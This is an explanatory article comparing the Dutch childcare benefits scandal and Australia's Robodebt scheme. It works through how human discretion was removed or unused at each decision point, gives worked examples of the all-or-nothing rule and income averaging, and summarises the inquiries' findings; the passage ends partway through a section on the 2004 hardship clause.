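# Automated welfare enforcement without human discretion: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt

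## The two schemes and where human judgement sat in them

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt, both in the 2010s, governments demanded welfare money back from very large numbers of people, many of whom owed nothing or far less than the demand. The Dutch tax office told parents to repay whole years of childcare benefit over small shortfalls or missing papers. Australia's welfare agency raised debts against benefit recipients by assuming they had earned their yearly income in equal fortnightly amounts. Both governments enforced their rules in bulk and left little room for anyone to look at individual cases. Both later apologised and paid money back.

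### The Dutch childcare benefit

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of what working parents spend on childcare, and the parents pay the rest as a personal contribution. The Benefits department of the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax office, pays the benefit in advance based on the parents' own estimate and settles the account after the year ends. A correction therefore tends to reach parents as a demand for money they have already paid to a nursery or childminder.

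The Dutch scandal has no launch date because it grew out of the way the tax office ran an existing benefit. According to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal*, an account of what a parliamentary committee found in 2020, the tax office from 2012 onwards regarded parents as fraudsters if they had filled in documents incorrectly or paid too little of their personal contribution. It also treated dual nationality as a reason for suspicion. The office withdrew the benefit without giving reasons and reclaimed what it had already paid, in some cases many tens of thousands of euros. The demands were this large because of the all-or-nothing rule, under which the tax office interpreted the law as cancelling the whole year's benefit for any shortfall in proof or payment.

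In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for disputes about benefits, abandoned the strict reading of the law. In 2020 the government began a programme to repay and compensate affected parents, and in January 2021 Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the affair.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, as the Australian media named it, had a clearer beginning. Australian income support for people who are studying or looking for work depends on their earnings each fortnight, which they report to Centrelink, the government's benefits programme. The Department of Human Services, later renamed Services Australia, ran Centrelink, and a separate Department of Social Services set the policy. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into Robodebt, traced its origin in an overview chapter in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Staff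 at Human Services conceived the scheme, and Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, agreed to its development in February 2015. The government adopted it in the budget that May as a savings measure.

The agency compared the income recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the Australian Taxation Office. Where the figures differed, it asked the recipient to explain the gap. If the recipient did not answer, or simply confirmed the annual figure, the agency used income averaging, which meant dividing the annual income in the tax records by 26 and treating the result as the recipient's income for every fortnight. Where an employer had reported a shorter period of work, the agency spread the income over that period instead. Any overpayment this calculation produced became a debt. The scheme reached back to the financial year 2010–11, so many of the letters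 went to people who had stopped receiving benefits long before.

Robodebt was automated for only part of its life. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a guide for the agency's staff, describes a pilot in early 2015, followed by several versions: a manual process, the Online Compliance Intervention, Employment Income Confirmation, and Check and Update Past Income. The online system received its first cases, about a thousand, in July 2016 and went into full operation that September. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes* gives the scheme's official dates as July 2015 to November 2019, which leaves out the pilot.

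| Date | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | A new legal framework for benefits takes effect, with the tax office in charge (2005) | The welfare agency begins matching employers' income reports against recipients' declarations (2004) |
| 2012 | The tax office begins to treat parents who make errors as fraudsters | Staff still investigate income discrepancies by hand |
| 2015 | | Pilot; budget approval (May); staff begin averaging by hand (July) |
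| 2016 | | Online system starts (July) and reaches full operation (September) |
| 2017 | National Ombudsman reports (August) | Commonwealth Ombudsman (April) and Senate committee (June) report |
| 2019 | Council of State abandons the all-or-nothing rule (October); Donner committee gives its first advice (November) | Ombudsman's follow-up report (April); government stops raising debts from averaged income alone (November) |
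| 2020 | Donner committee gives its final advice (March); compensation operation begins; interrogation committee reports (December) | Government announces refunds (May); Morrison, by now prime minister, apologises (June); government settles a class action (November) |
| 2021 | Rutte cabinet resigns (January) | |
| 2022–2023 | | Royal Commission begins (August 2022) and reports (July 2023) |
| 2024 | Parliamentary committee of inquiry reports (February) | |
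| 2026 | | National Anti-Corruption Commission reports (March) |

### The inquiries

Much of what outsiders know about the inside of these schemes comes from eight public bodies, four in each country. In the Netherlands:

- The National Ombudsman, who handles citizens' complaints about government, reported in 2017 on the tax office's harsh treatment of 232 families.
- The Donner committee, an advisory panel under the former minister Piet Hein Donner, advised the government in 2019 and 2020 on the handling of the benefit and on redress for parents.
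- The parliamentary interrogation committee, under the MP Chris van Dam, questioned ministers and officials and published its report, *Unprecedented injustice*, in December 2020.
- The parliamentary committee of inquiry, under the MP Michiel van Nispen, took up the question that its predecessor had left open, how this could have happened; the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* summarises its conclusions of February 2024.

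In Australia:

- The Commonwealth Ombudsman, the national complaints body, examined the online system in Glenn (2017), *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, and two years later checked whether the departments had carried out its recommendations, in Manthorpe (2019), *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System*.
- A Senate committee, whose report the Parliament of Australia (2017) published that June, looked at data matching, at the agency's communication with recipients and at how people could challenge a debt.
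- The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses, investigated how, by whom and why the government had set up the scheme and kept it going.
- The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) investigated the conduct of six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, and did not re-examine the scheme as a whole.

### Discretion and the four decision points

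Judgement can enter a welfare decision at four points: establishing the facts, such as what a person earned or what parents paid for childcare; setting the amount that follows from those facts; deciding whether and how to collect it; and reviewing the decision if the person objects.

Discretion is narrower than judgement. It is an official's legal power to choose between outcomes based on the individual case, for instance to reclaim part of a sum instead of all of it. An official who works out a person's earnings from payslips uses judgement but may have no discretion, since the payslips and the law determine the answer. A human step is a point at which a person must examine a case before the decision takes effect. It need not involve discretion, since the official may examine the file closely and still believe that only one outcome is lawful. An automated decision is a decision, or a decisive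 part of one, that software produces without a person examining the case.

In Australia the change at these points was abrupt. The table compares the agency's manual reviews from before 2015 with the online system as it worked from September 2016, following Glenn's step-by-step account.

| Decision point | Australia, before | Australia, during |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing the facts | Staff: a compliance officer asks the recipient for payslips, then the employer for payroll records | The recipient, who must supply past fortnightly pay; failing that, nobody, and software averages the tax figure |
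| Setting the amount | Staff, who enter fortnightly pay into a calculation tool and decide whether to add a 10% recovery fee | Software, usually including the fee; staff only if the software flags a problem with the recipient's evidence |
| Deciding whether and how to collect | Staff, through the agency's ordinary recovery process | The same process, now starting from a notice that no official need have seen |
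| Reviewing a contested decision | Staff, then a tribunal, if the recipient asks | Software accepts some new evidence within preset limits; otherwise staff, then a tribunal, if the recipient asks |

The manual process was slow, which limited how many people it could reach. Tax data showed roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. Staff ranked them by risk and investigated about 20,000, because the agency lacked the resources to check the rest by hand. Officers could average a person's annual income, but the guidelines allowed this only after they had tried every possible means of getting the real figures. The online system sent out about 20,000 letters a week, according to *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues at the Ombudsman's office. To reach that volume, the agency had to stop asking employers for records.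 Holmes found that employees also deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online instead of speaking to staff.

Accounts differ on how much had changed. Meers and colleagues argued that the method of calculating debts was the same as before and that the difference lay in the quality of the information used. Holmes, in the overview chapter that the Tasmanian Times reprinted, counted five significant differences. The first was that tax data, which had previously only prompted an investigation, now served as proof. The two descriptions are compatible. Software had also done the arithmetic under the manual system, but the agency removed the officer who found out which figures to enter. Because the law ties entitlement to actual fortnightly income, finding those figures had involved most of the judgement.

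In the interim version of 2015, keeping a person in the process was not enough to restore that judgement. From July of that year, compliance officers took on 100,000 cases and calculated the debts themselves, but they no longer approached employers. If a recipient failed to respond within 21 days, they averaged the tax figure, just as the software would later do. Officers still helped people who did respond. Glenn pointed out that everyone who answered in this phase had spoken to someone who could listen to an explanation and guide them through what to provide, and he thought the project team had failed to see how much would be lost once the process moved online. The agency planned to send anyone with a recorded vulnerability, such as homelessness or a psychiatric illness, a letter asking them to call, and staff would then do the review or help with it. However, the vulnerability flags came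 from a different system that tracked jobseekers' obligations, and they missed people.

One of them was a woman whom Glenn calls Ms C. She had studied in 2013 while working casually for several employers, and in October 2016 she received a letter about a discrepancy for that year. She found the online system hard to navigate and agreed with the annual totals, and the software calculated a debt of $4,386.09. One former employer had closed and another had archived its records. She asked for a reassessment on 2 November and later sent payslips, but on 9 December a debt collection agency demanded immediate payment of the full sum. A manual reassessment cut the debt to $507.55 in January 2017. The Ombudsman chose her case from complaints, so it cannot show how common such errors were. In her case, collection began before anyone had weighed her evidence, and a person reassessed the debt only after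 she asked.

### What "automated" meant in each country

The Netherlands had no comparable break. The tax office had always run the benefit as a mass process, and people held the same posts before and after 2012. The "before" column describes how the office ordinarily handled the benefit in the preceding years, and some of the strictness may well predate 2012.

| Decision point | Netherlands, before about 2012 | Netherlands, during |
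|---|---|---|
| Establishing the facts | Parents, who supply the figures; staff check some files | A risk model helps select files; staff demand papers; parents must prove their case |
| Setting the amount | Software and staff, from the parents' figures | Staff, under the all-or-nothing rule; nobody weighs how small the shortfall is |
| Deciding whether and how to collect | Staff | Staff, with little or no regard to the family's situation |
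| Reviewing a contested decision | Staff, then the administrative courts | Staff, then the administrative courts, both holding to the strict reading |

The risk model was software that scored applications so that staff knew which ones to check. It could bring a family under suspicion, which had consequences of its own, but an official worked out what the family owed, and a judge reviewed that if the parents appealed. NL Times reported that the committee under Van Dam blamed the courts for upholding an "iron-clad" application of rules that did not necessarily follow from the law. People were involved at almost every point in the Dutch scheme, but they exercised hardly any discretion because they believed the rule left them none.

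Robodebt's software, by contrast, calculated the debts. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, quote the Royal Commission's finding that in the online phase there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". This was automated decision-making in the strict sense, though crude, since the program followed fixed rules and learned nothing from data. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* uses a wider definition that includes software automating only part of the fact-finding. The Dutch risk model also meets that definition, but calling both schemes "automated" hides the fact that Dutch officials approved demands that no computer had required them to make.

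The two schemes were most alike in how they established the facts. In both, the agency shifted the burden of proof onto recipients and treated gaps in the paperwork as money owed. Dutch parents had to account for a full year of childcare costs. Australians had to document their pay fortnight by fortnight for periods up to five years earlier, although the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

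## How each rule turned small discrepancies into large debts

Dutch repayment demands were based on two laws. Under the Childcare Act (Wet kinderopvang), parents could claim a percentage of the costs they had to pay for childcare arranged under a written contract with the provider. The percentage was higher for families with lower incomes. The General Income-Dependent Schemes Act, usually called by its Dutch abbreviation, Awir, governed how the tax office paid benefits out and got money back.

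### The Dutch calculation

Under the original text of the Awir, Staatsblad's *Algemene wet inkomensafhankelijke regelingen* (2005), parents apply, and if the tax office does not expect to make a final award within eight weeks, it pays an advance equal to the amount it expects to award. Advances are the norm because the final award usually has to wait for the parents' income tax assessment. The office pays a full-year advance in twelve monthly instalments, starting in the December before. After the year ends, it makes the final award and subtracts the advance. If the advance was larger than the award, article 26 makes the parent liable for the reclaimed sum "in its entirety".

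Parents must also supply any information relevant to the claim on request. If they miss the deadline, the office sends a reminder with a new one. If they miss that too, the office sets the benefit amount itself.

Suppose a family's childcare costs €15,000 in a year and its income entitles it to 90% of that. The tax office advances €13,500, leaving the parents to pay €1,500. They pay only €1,200, so they still owe the provider €300. A proportional rule would set the benefit at 90% of the €14,700 actually paid, or €13,230, and the parents would repay €270. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the tax office set the benefit at zero and demanded the full €13,500 back.

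| Illustrative family | All-or-nothing rule | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Advance received | €13,500 | €13,500 |
| Final benefit | €0 | €13,230 |
| Repayment demand | €13,500 | €270 |
| What the year's care costs the parents in the end, including the €300 they still owe | €15,000 | €1,770 |

If *C* is the year's costs, *P* is what the parents paid the provider and *b* is the benefit percentage, the proportional demand is *b* × (*C* − *P*). The all-or-nothing demand is *b* × *C*, however small the gap between *C* and *P*. The all-or-nothing demand is therefore *C* / (*C* − *P*) times as large, which is 50 times for this family and would have been 150 times if they had fallen only €100 short. Parents who came closest to paying in full therefore faced the largest demands relative to their shortfall.

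The government later adopted a proportional method. In a hypothetical example of this method from Staatscourant's *Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (2019), a ministerial decree, a provider bills €10,000, the parents receive €9,000 in advance and pay €9,500, and the tax office reclaims €450. Under the old rule, the office would have reclaimed the full €9,000.

Real shortfalls could be smaller still. *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Omtzigt and Snel, 2019), an exchange between the MP Pieter Omtzigt and Menno Snel, the state secretary for finance, discusses a parent who lost the whole benefit for 2013 after the tax office found a gap between bills and payments. The gap was between €115 and €215, depending on which statements the office used. At a hearing in October 2018, the judge thought the bank statements showed that the parent had paid enough, and the state's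 lawyer offered to have the tax office look again. The office then put the gap at €115 but maintained that the parent had no right to any benefit for that year. Snel said this followed from the case law of the time. The parent won in April 2019, when the Council of State accepted that a gap could be too small to matter.

### What article 26 did and did not require

The debt was €13,500 rather than €270 because the tax office set the benefit at nil instead of reducing it proportionally. That step came from the way the office and the courts read the Childcare Act's provisions on costs. Article 26 of the Awir required families to repay in full only the debt left once the office had settled the benefit, which would have been €270 with a proportional award. The office handled income errors differently under the Awir. If a family earned more than it had estimated, the office recalculated the benefit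 at the new income, and the family repaid the difference.

Until October 2019, the Council of State held that Article 26 of the Awir was mandatory and that nothing in the Awir allowed the tax office to waive a claim, reduce it, or recover the money from anyone other than the claimant. The Council summarised this reading in a ruling annotated by Drahmann and Jongkind (2020).

The text of the Awir gives this reading some support. Its hardship clause, article 47, covers only the rules that exclude people with too much wealth, and only groups of cases for which ministers make a special regulation. Since parliament wrote such a narrow exception, it presumably did not intend to give officials a wide one for repayments.

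Parts of the text also count against the strict reading. Article 26 requires the parent to pay but does not specify how much the office must claim, and the Council of State later changed its mind on roughly this point. Under other articles, the office "may" revise an advance and, if new facts turn up, "may" revise a final award. The penalty provisions also fit badly with the strict reading. In the 2005 text, a parent who caused an overpayment deliberately or through gross negligence faced a fine of 25% of the reclaimed sum, up to €5,000. The parents in the example, whom nobody accuses of anything, lose €13,230 on top of the true overpayment.

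The strict reading had weaker support in the Childcare Act. The Act based the size of the benefit on the cost of care and the parents' means, both of which remain when €300 goes unpaid. Drahmann and Jongkind report in a further note that the Council of State eventually interpreted the same articles as allowing a benefit based on partial payment. The tax office followed the rule as the courts had stated it, but that rule may never have been the best reading of the Act.

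The Awir's collection rules made a repayment demand hard to escape. Parents had two months to pay. After that, the office could deduct the debt from any other benefit it administered or from an income tax refund, and it could hold a partner liable for the whole sum. It could also grant more time, under conditions, but a family that owed €13,500 still had to repay all of it.

### The Australian calculation

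Australian income support payments fell gradually as a recipient's earnings in each benefit fortnight rose, so someone who under-declared by a small amount should have owed a small sum. Anderson (2023), a later Commonwealth Ombudsman, found in *Lessons in lawfulness* that the Social Security Act, as it stood from 2003 until December 2020, did not permit the agency to spread employment income evenly over two or more fortnights.

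Suppose a benefit pays $550 a fortnight less half of any income above $100. A person earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims the benefit for the other 13, earning nothing. The correct benefit is 13 × $550 = $7,150, which is what the person received, so they owe nothing. The tax record shows only the year's total income of $26,000. Income averaging divides this by 26 and assumes the person earned $1,000 every fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to 550 − (1,000 − 100) / 2 = $100. The agency therefore calculates an entitlement of $1,300 for the 13 fortnights and raises a debt of $5,850. The 10% recovery fee would bring it to $6,435.

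The result depends on the dates the employer gave to the tax office. Had the employer reported a job lasting six months, the whole $26,000 would have fallen outside the period on benefit. In practice the dates could be wrong or, for casual workers, right and still of no use. Two of Glenn's case studies illustrate this:

- Ms H told the agency that she had stopped working for a business in November 2010, before she claimed. The tax data had her working there for the whole financial year. The system averaged her pay across that year, and her total debt, which also involved a second employer, came to $5,874.53. The agency eventually reduced it to zero.
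- Mr S was a casual security guard whose shifts varied and who said that he claimed only for periods without work. He confirmed his annual income online because the figure was correct, and the agency raised a debt of $3,777.43. That too went to zero after he asked for a reassessment and supplied more detail.

The case of Deanna Amato, who took the government to court over her debt in 2019, closely resembled the invented example. She worked full time for the first half of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit for the second half. She told the Royal Commission it was "really obvious" that the agency had averaged her income over the whole year, The Conversation reported.

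### When averaging errs in the other direction

Averaging does not always inflate a debt. The table applies the same illustrative benefit rule to different income patterns. In the first two rows, the employer's record covers the full year, and in the other three, the person is on benefit in both fortnights.

| Income pattern | Correct benefit | Benefit after averaging | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
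| $2,000 in 13 fortnights off benefit, then nothing in 13 on benefit | $7,150 | $1,300 | A debt of $5,850 where none exists |
| $1,000 in 13 fortnights on benefit, all undeclared, then nothing in 13 off benefit | $1,300 | $4,550 | A debt of $2,600 where the person owes $5,850 |
| $0 and $200 | $1,050 | $1,100 | $50 too generous |
| $300 and $700 | $700 | $700 | No error |
| $0 and $2,000 | $550 | $200 | $350 too harsh |

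The last three rows follow from how the benefit varies with income. Between $100 and $1,200 of fortnightly income, each extra dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents, so averaging within this range doesn't change the total. Income below $100 doesn't reduce the benefit. Averaging fortnights of $0 and $200 therefore raises the total benefit, because it moves $100 into the unused allowance of the other fortnight. Above $1,200 the benefit is already zero, so further earnings don't reduce it. Averaging can lower the total benefit by moving these earnings into a lower-income fortnight, where each dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. In mathematical terms, the benefit is a concave function of income around the lower threshold and a convex one around the upper.

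The same effect is most extreme for income earned off benefit, which should not affect the payment at all. In the first two rows of the table, the person who declared everything correctly gets a bill for $5,850, while the person who concealed $13,000 of earnings owes $5,850 and gets a bill for less than half of it. Averaging could therefore bill people who had reported correctly and underbill people who had cheated.

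Glenn accepted that averaging had favoured some recipients and overstated the debts of others. He asked the agency whether it had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, and it had not. He concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS" (the Department of Human Services) when it made the decision. This is fair for the arithmetic, since the software would calculate the right debt for anyone who managed to enter their pay for each fortnight. But the law based entitlement on fortnightly income, which an annual total does not show, so a recipient who correctly confirmed the total had done little to establish what they owed.

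### Who the averaging hit

Averaging is safest for people whose pay is steady throughout the period it covers, and few benefit recipients had steady pay. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed departmental data for the Royal Commission covering the financial years 2010–11 to 2018–19. He wrote in The Conversation that, among recipients with any earnings, income was stable over the year for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, around 5% of unemployed people on Newstart and students on Austudy, and between 5% and 10% of people on parenting payments. Of those whose income varied, more than 90% had periods when it differed from their own average by over $100 a fortnight, and more than 80% had periods when it differed by over $200.

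Many people also received benefits for only part of a year. In 2015–16, about 783,000 people were receiving Newstart at the start of the financial year, around 500,000 joined during it and 325,000 left. Averaging distorted income most for people who found or lost a job midway through the year. Students were also exposed, because the Australian academic year starts near the beginning of the calendar year and the financial year starts in July, so someone who moved from work to study would typically do so in the middle of a financial year.

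Casual work was a further source of error. In 2014 nearly 40% of casual workers did not work the same hours each week, and about 53% had pay that varied between pay periods. Robodebt was therefore most likely to go wrong for people who had taken the kind of work that governments encouraged. Whiteford pointed out that governments had amended the social security laws more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work. Some changes, such as the Working Credit for unemployed people, let them keep more of their benefit when they did.

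According to these figures, the averaged income was wrong for almost everyone with earnings. It doesn't follow that nearly every debt was too high, because a person with irregular pay may also have under-declared it, and in the middle range of the illustrative rule the errors cancel out. The older, manual method was also imperfect. Since at least 2003 the agency had spread income through a practice called income apportionment, which Anderson examined and distinguished from Robodebt. It could put earnings in the wrong fortnight even without annual tax data, and it affected about 100,000 actual or potential debts.

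Officers had used averaging before Robodebt, as a last resort in manual reviews. They often had the recipient's agreement that the average matched their actual income, according to a passage of the Royal Commission's report that Self-Employed Australia reposted. This was a sensible shortcut for somebody on a fixed weekly wage, but Robodebt averaged incomes without that agreement. The Royal Commission found that the scheme was inaccurate and did not comply with the Act's provisions on calculating income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024).

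### A harsh rule and a wrong proxy

In the Dutch example, the €300 shortfall was real, but the rule imposed an unjustly large debt for it. The Australian benefit rule was mild, reducing the payment by 50 cents per dollar in the illustration, but the agency applied it to earnings the person might never have had in that fortnight. It used annual income, which was easy to measure, as a proxy for the fortnightly earnings that legally determined the benefit.

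Checking individual cases would catch the Australian fault much more reliably than the Dutch one. When Ms D, another of Glenn's complainants, handed in her payslips, a member of staff recalculated her debt and cut it from $2,203.24 to $332.21. That required no discretion, because the officer applied the same benefit rule to the right figures. The Dutch parent with the €115 gap also got a review, as the state's lawyer had offered at the hearing, but it changed nothing because the office already had the facts roughly right. That parent needed a different rule, or an official with the power to depart from the existing one.

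A careful check of a Dutch file could show that the parents had paid after all, or that a document the office thought missing was there, and this would have saved the whole year's benefit. In Australia, a check helped only if the person doing it did not rely on the proxy. Ms H asked for a reassessment in November 2016 and uploaded bank statements and an employment contract. A compliance officer repeated the software's mistake, deciding that she had worked for the business all year, and let the debt stand. By her account, the agency later told her that without payslips and a separation certificate there was nothing she could do.

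The Dutch rule could be corrected without a person reviewing every case. The formula in the Staatscourant decree needs only the bill, the payments and the benefit percentage, so software can apply it as easily as the old one. Payments count if parents make them before 1 March of the following year, or later under a written payment plan of up to a year. The office may use its judgement to depart from these conditions if a late payment was not the parents' fault, but not if they simply lacked the money.

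A proportional calculation would have barely helped the mother in the ruling that Drahmann and Jongkind annotated, however. She had five children and lived on a minimum income. According to her, staff at a childminding agency had applied for €34,566 in advances for 2010 in her name, and the money went to the agency's bank account. When she did not answer the tax office's requests for information about her costs, it set the benefit at nil. A court later convicted two people from the agency over false applications, including hers. By her uncontested account, the children had received hardly any care, so she would have had almost no costs to count and would still have owed nearly all of the €34,566. She could have avoided the debt only if an official could decline to collect a correctly calculated amount from a fraud victim, and the tax office's position was that article 26 made her liable for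 all of it.

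## What the Dutch inquiries found

Four Dutch inquiries reported on the affair between 2017 and 2024, and each took up questions that the earlier ones had left open.

| Inquiry | Question | Material | Outside its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Ombudsman (August 2017) | How the tax office treated 232 families who used one childminding agency | A complaint from the parents' lawyer; instructions and reports requested from the tax office | Other agencies |
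| Donner committee (November 2019, March 2020) | What went wrong in that case and similar ones, and what the parents should get | Papers it requested from the finance ministry | The political decisions behind the policy |
| Interrogation committee under Chris van Dam (December 2020) | What ministers and senior officials knew between 2013 and November 2019 | Public documents, papers demanded from the cabinet, sworn hearings in November 2020 | Junior officials, blacklists, risk profiles, compensation |
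| Committee of inquiry under Michiel van Nispen (February 2024) | How thirty years of fraud policy came to fail citizens | Demanded documents, private interviews, 40 public hearings, a university study | Officials' intentions, compensation |

### The customers of one agency

The Ombudsman's case concerned Dadim, an agency that put parents in touch with childminders. The tax office called the case CAF 11, after the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators, a team created in August 2013 to pursue people who organised benefit fraud or made it possible. The team investigated agencies and nurseries but could not stop benefits itself. It advised the Benefits department, which decided what to do about the parents.

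The most detailed account of the case is in the Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the report of Van Dam's committee to the Dutch House of Representatives, the Tweede Kamer. In 2011 the municipal health service, which inspects childcare, had sent in two tips about Dadim. The CAF team visited 16 childminders in late 2013 and went through the agency's records in May 2014. After consulting tax investigators and public prosecutors, the tax office concluded that there was no fraud at the agency. The Benefits department pursued its customers all the same:

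1. It took the agency's whole customer list, without first looking for parents whose own files were suspicious.
2. It set a future date on which everybody's benefit would stop, a method staff called the "soft stop". Until then, parents could send in papers to prove their entitlement.
3. It demanded many documents and checked them severely. The department's managers had decided in 2013 not to send reminders.
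4. In almost every case it confirmed the stop and reclaimed the benefit for 2012, 2013 and 2014. A single missing paper could cost a family several years' benefit. From September 2014 the parents could not apply again.
5. It did not tell parents which papers were missing or wrong, so they had little to argue with when they objected. Some objections lay untouched for two years, and the staff who handled them were not independent of the first decision.
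6. If parents then asked for a payment plan that they could afford, the office could refuse by attributing the debt to intent or gross negligence.

Very small errors could lead to full repayment at the fourth step. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), a set of written answers to MPs, Van Nispen's committee listed a wrong date of birth, a wrong hourly rate and a missing signature among these errors. Roeland Cooijmans, a former judge in Rotterdam, told the committee about cases in which the problem was a child's missing address or postcode, although nobody disputed that the child lived at home and had been in childcare.

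The Ombudsman opened his investigation in November 2016. The parents' lawyer, González Pérez, had approached him earlier, but he had twice referred her to the tax office's own complaints department. He concluded that the office had treated the parents unfairly and left them in an impossible position for a long time, with serious money problems. He recommended that the office follow the procedure parliament had intended, say in each refusal which documents were missing, and offer the parents an apology and some compensation.

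Sending parents a reminder or telling them which document is missing requires no discretion, and the Ombudsman found that the law already required the office to give them a second chance to supply documents. At first the office restored that second chance only in CAF cases, fraud investigations and its most intensive checks. It extended this to more cases in 2020, after press reports and further questions from the Ombudsman.

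### Why the office treated parents as a group

Senior officials knew that group treatment would affect innocent people. In February 2014 the tax office's fraud management team reviewed the CAF approach, and Blokpoel, then the office's general director, said that 80% of the customers on a typical list were in the wrong and 20% in the right. He later testified that the percentages were assumptions and that he had meant them as a warning. Van Dam's committee found no figures to support them. The finance ministry's reconstructions put the number of parents at Dadim at about 302, so if 20% were in the right, the office would stop the benefits of some 60 families who had done nothing wrong.

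Veld, the director-general, accepted the approach. He testified that he did so on condition that people could get wrong decisions corrected, but in practice they hardly could. The team resolved to tell ministers about the 20%, but the item stayed on its action list for a long time and then disappeared. In the same month the team lowered the threshold for stopping a benefit from serious doubt to reasonable doubt.

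The Ministry of Social Affairs, which set childcare policy, used parents to put pressure on agencies. In late 2013 it began a project to push poor childminding agencies out of business, partly by having the tax office stop the benefits of customers with faulty paperwork, which would cut off the agencies' income. The proposal called these customers "fraudulent parents", while also stating that at most agencies and for most parents something was wrong in the contracts or timesheets. Lodewijk Asscher, the minister, approved the project and later testified that he had not realised what it meant for parents. Officials in both ministries used plenty of judgement about customer lists, but not about the families on them.

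### The Donner committee

Because the Ombudsman had examined only one agency, the government could regard the case as an isolated mistake. When Snel became state secretary for finance in October 2017, his officials told him that the office had changed its method of stopping benefits in 2016, and he believed the problems were over or nearly over. The office apologised only where its own later check showed that a parent had been entitled to the benefit, and parents who wanted compensation had to claim damages individually. Questions from journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws led officials to re-examine the case. On 4 June 2019 Snel learned that the office had treated the CAF 11 parents as potential fraudsters without adequate grounds.

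The cabinet had set up the Donner committee a month earlier. In its first advice, of 14 November 2019, the committee found "institutional bias" in the group treatment of the CAF 11 parents. The term refers to a fault in the working method. If the method presumes that parents are in the wrong before anyone has read their files, a fair-minded official who follows it will reach much the same result as a hostile one. In March 2020 the committee's final advice and a report by the government's internal auditors established that the problems went beyond CAF 11 and that the rules were harsh.

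The advice led to quick payments, and by 24 December 2019, 280 of the 287 parents whom the government then counted in CAF 11 had received compensation. Van Dam's committee still thought that Snel could have paid in June instead of waiting for Donner's advice. The cabinet had waited because it worried about legal risks and setting a precedent, and because it hoped that outside advice would convince MPs and parents more than its own plan. The cost of compensating these parents was not an obstacle.

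### The label that barred a payment plan

The Donner committee's first advice did not deal with the last step, the finding of intent or gross negligence. Ordinarily, a parent with a repayment demand could ask for a personal payment plan, and the office would set a monthly sum that suited the family's finances. After two years it stopped collecting what remained, although it could keep deducting from other payments for another three years.

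Parents lost this option if the office thought it plausible that the debt was due to intent or gross negligence. They then had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, whatever they earned. A demand for €13,500 meant paying €562.50 a month. *Speech Michiel van Nispen* (2024), given at the presentation of his committee's report, quotes Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a mother who had received a demand for €125,000. Over 24 months, such a debt comes to more than €5,200 a month. If parents fell behind, the office could seize a car or force the sale of a home, in principle with no time limit. Parents could also lose access to debt counselling.

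The office applied the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019, according to figures given by state secretary Alexandra van Huffelen in 2020. A few months later she reported that the label was unjustified by current standards in 94% of a sample. The office could therefore rarely show that it had grounds for a very damaging accusation. But the figure includes cases in which officials had failed to record their reasons properly or explain them to the parent, so it does not show that 94% of these people had acted in good faith.

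According to internal notes from 2019, the office used the label to turn down about two-thirds of requests for a personal plan, often without a second official reviewing the decision. A common reason for the label was that the parent had been late in reporting that childcare had ended. The office also used a threshold amount, which made childcare benefit the main source of labels because its debts were the largest. A memo from February 2016, which surfaced only the day after the committee's last hearing, proposed labelling everyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, without any check, to clear 7,000 requests quickly. The committee could not establish whether the office had done this. If it did, it was judging parents' state of mind by the size of their debts, which under the all-or-nothing rule bore almost no relation even to the size of their mistakes.

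The timing of the label also misled judges. Van Nispen's committee explained to the Tweede Kamer that the office decided on intent only after a repayment demand was final and the parent had asked for a payment plan. A different department made this decision. The official defending the demand in court could therefore say in good faith that the parent had shown no intent and would be free of the debt after 24 affordable instalments, but a colleague could still apply the label later. A judge with doubts about a harsh demand might have believed the payment plan would soften it.

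### Where someone could have departed from the rule

The committee chaired by Chris van Dam heard ministers, former ministers, senior officials and other insiders under oath from 16 to 26 November 2020. Van Dam (2020) said in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* that ministers and senior officials could have chosen differently at several moments since the benefit began, and could have prevented, reduced or repaired the harm. Four moments in the committee's reconstruction stand out for the all-or-nothing rule.

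In 2004 the advisory division of the Council of State recommended that the Awir should let the tax office depart from its rules in unforeseen or distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that the Benefits department handled so many payments that it had to run like a machine, and that exceptions would disrupt it. MPs drafted an amendment with a general hardship clause but never put it to a vote. Joop Wijn, then state secretary for finance, told them that the office would reclaim money flexibly and pay close attention to what people could afford. Parliament accepted this assurance instead of a hardship clause, which left officials without a general legal power to make exceptions for individual parents.

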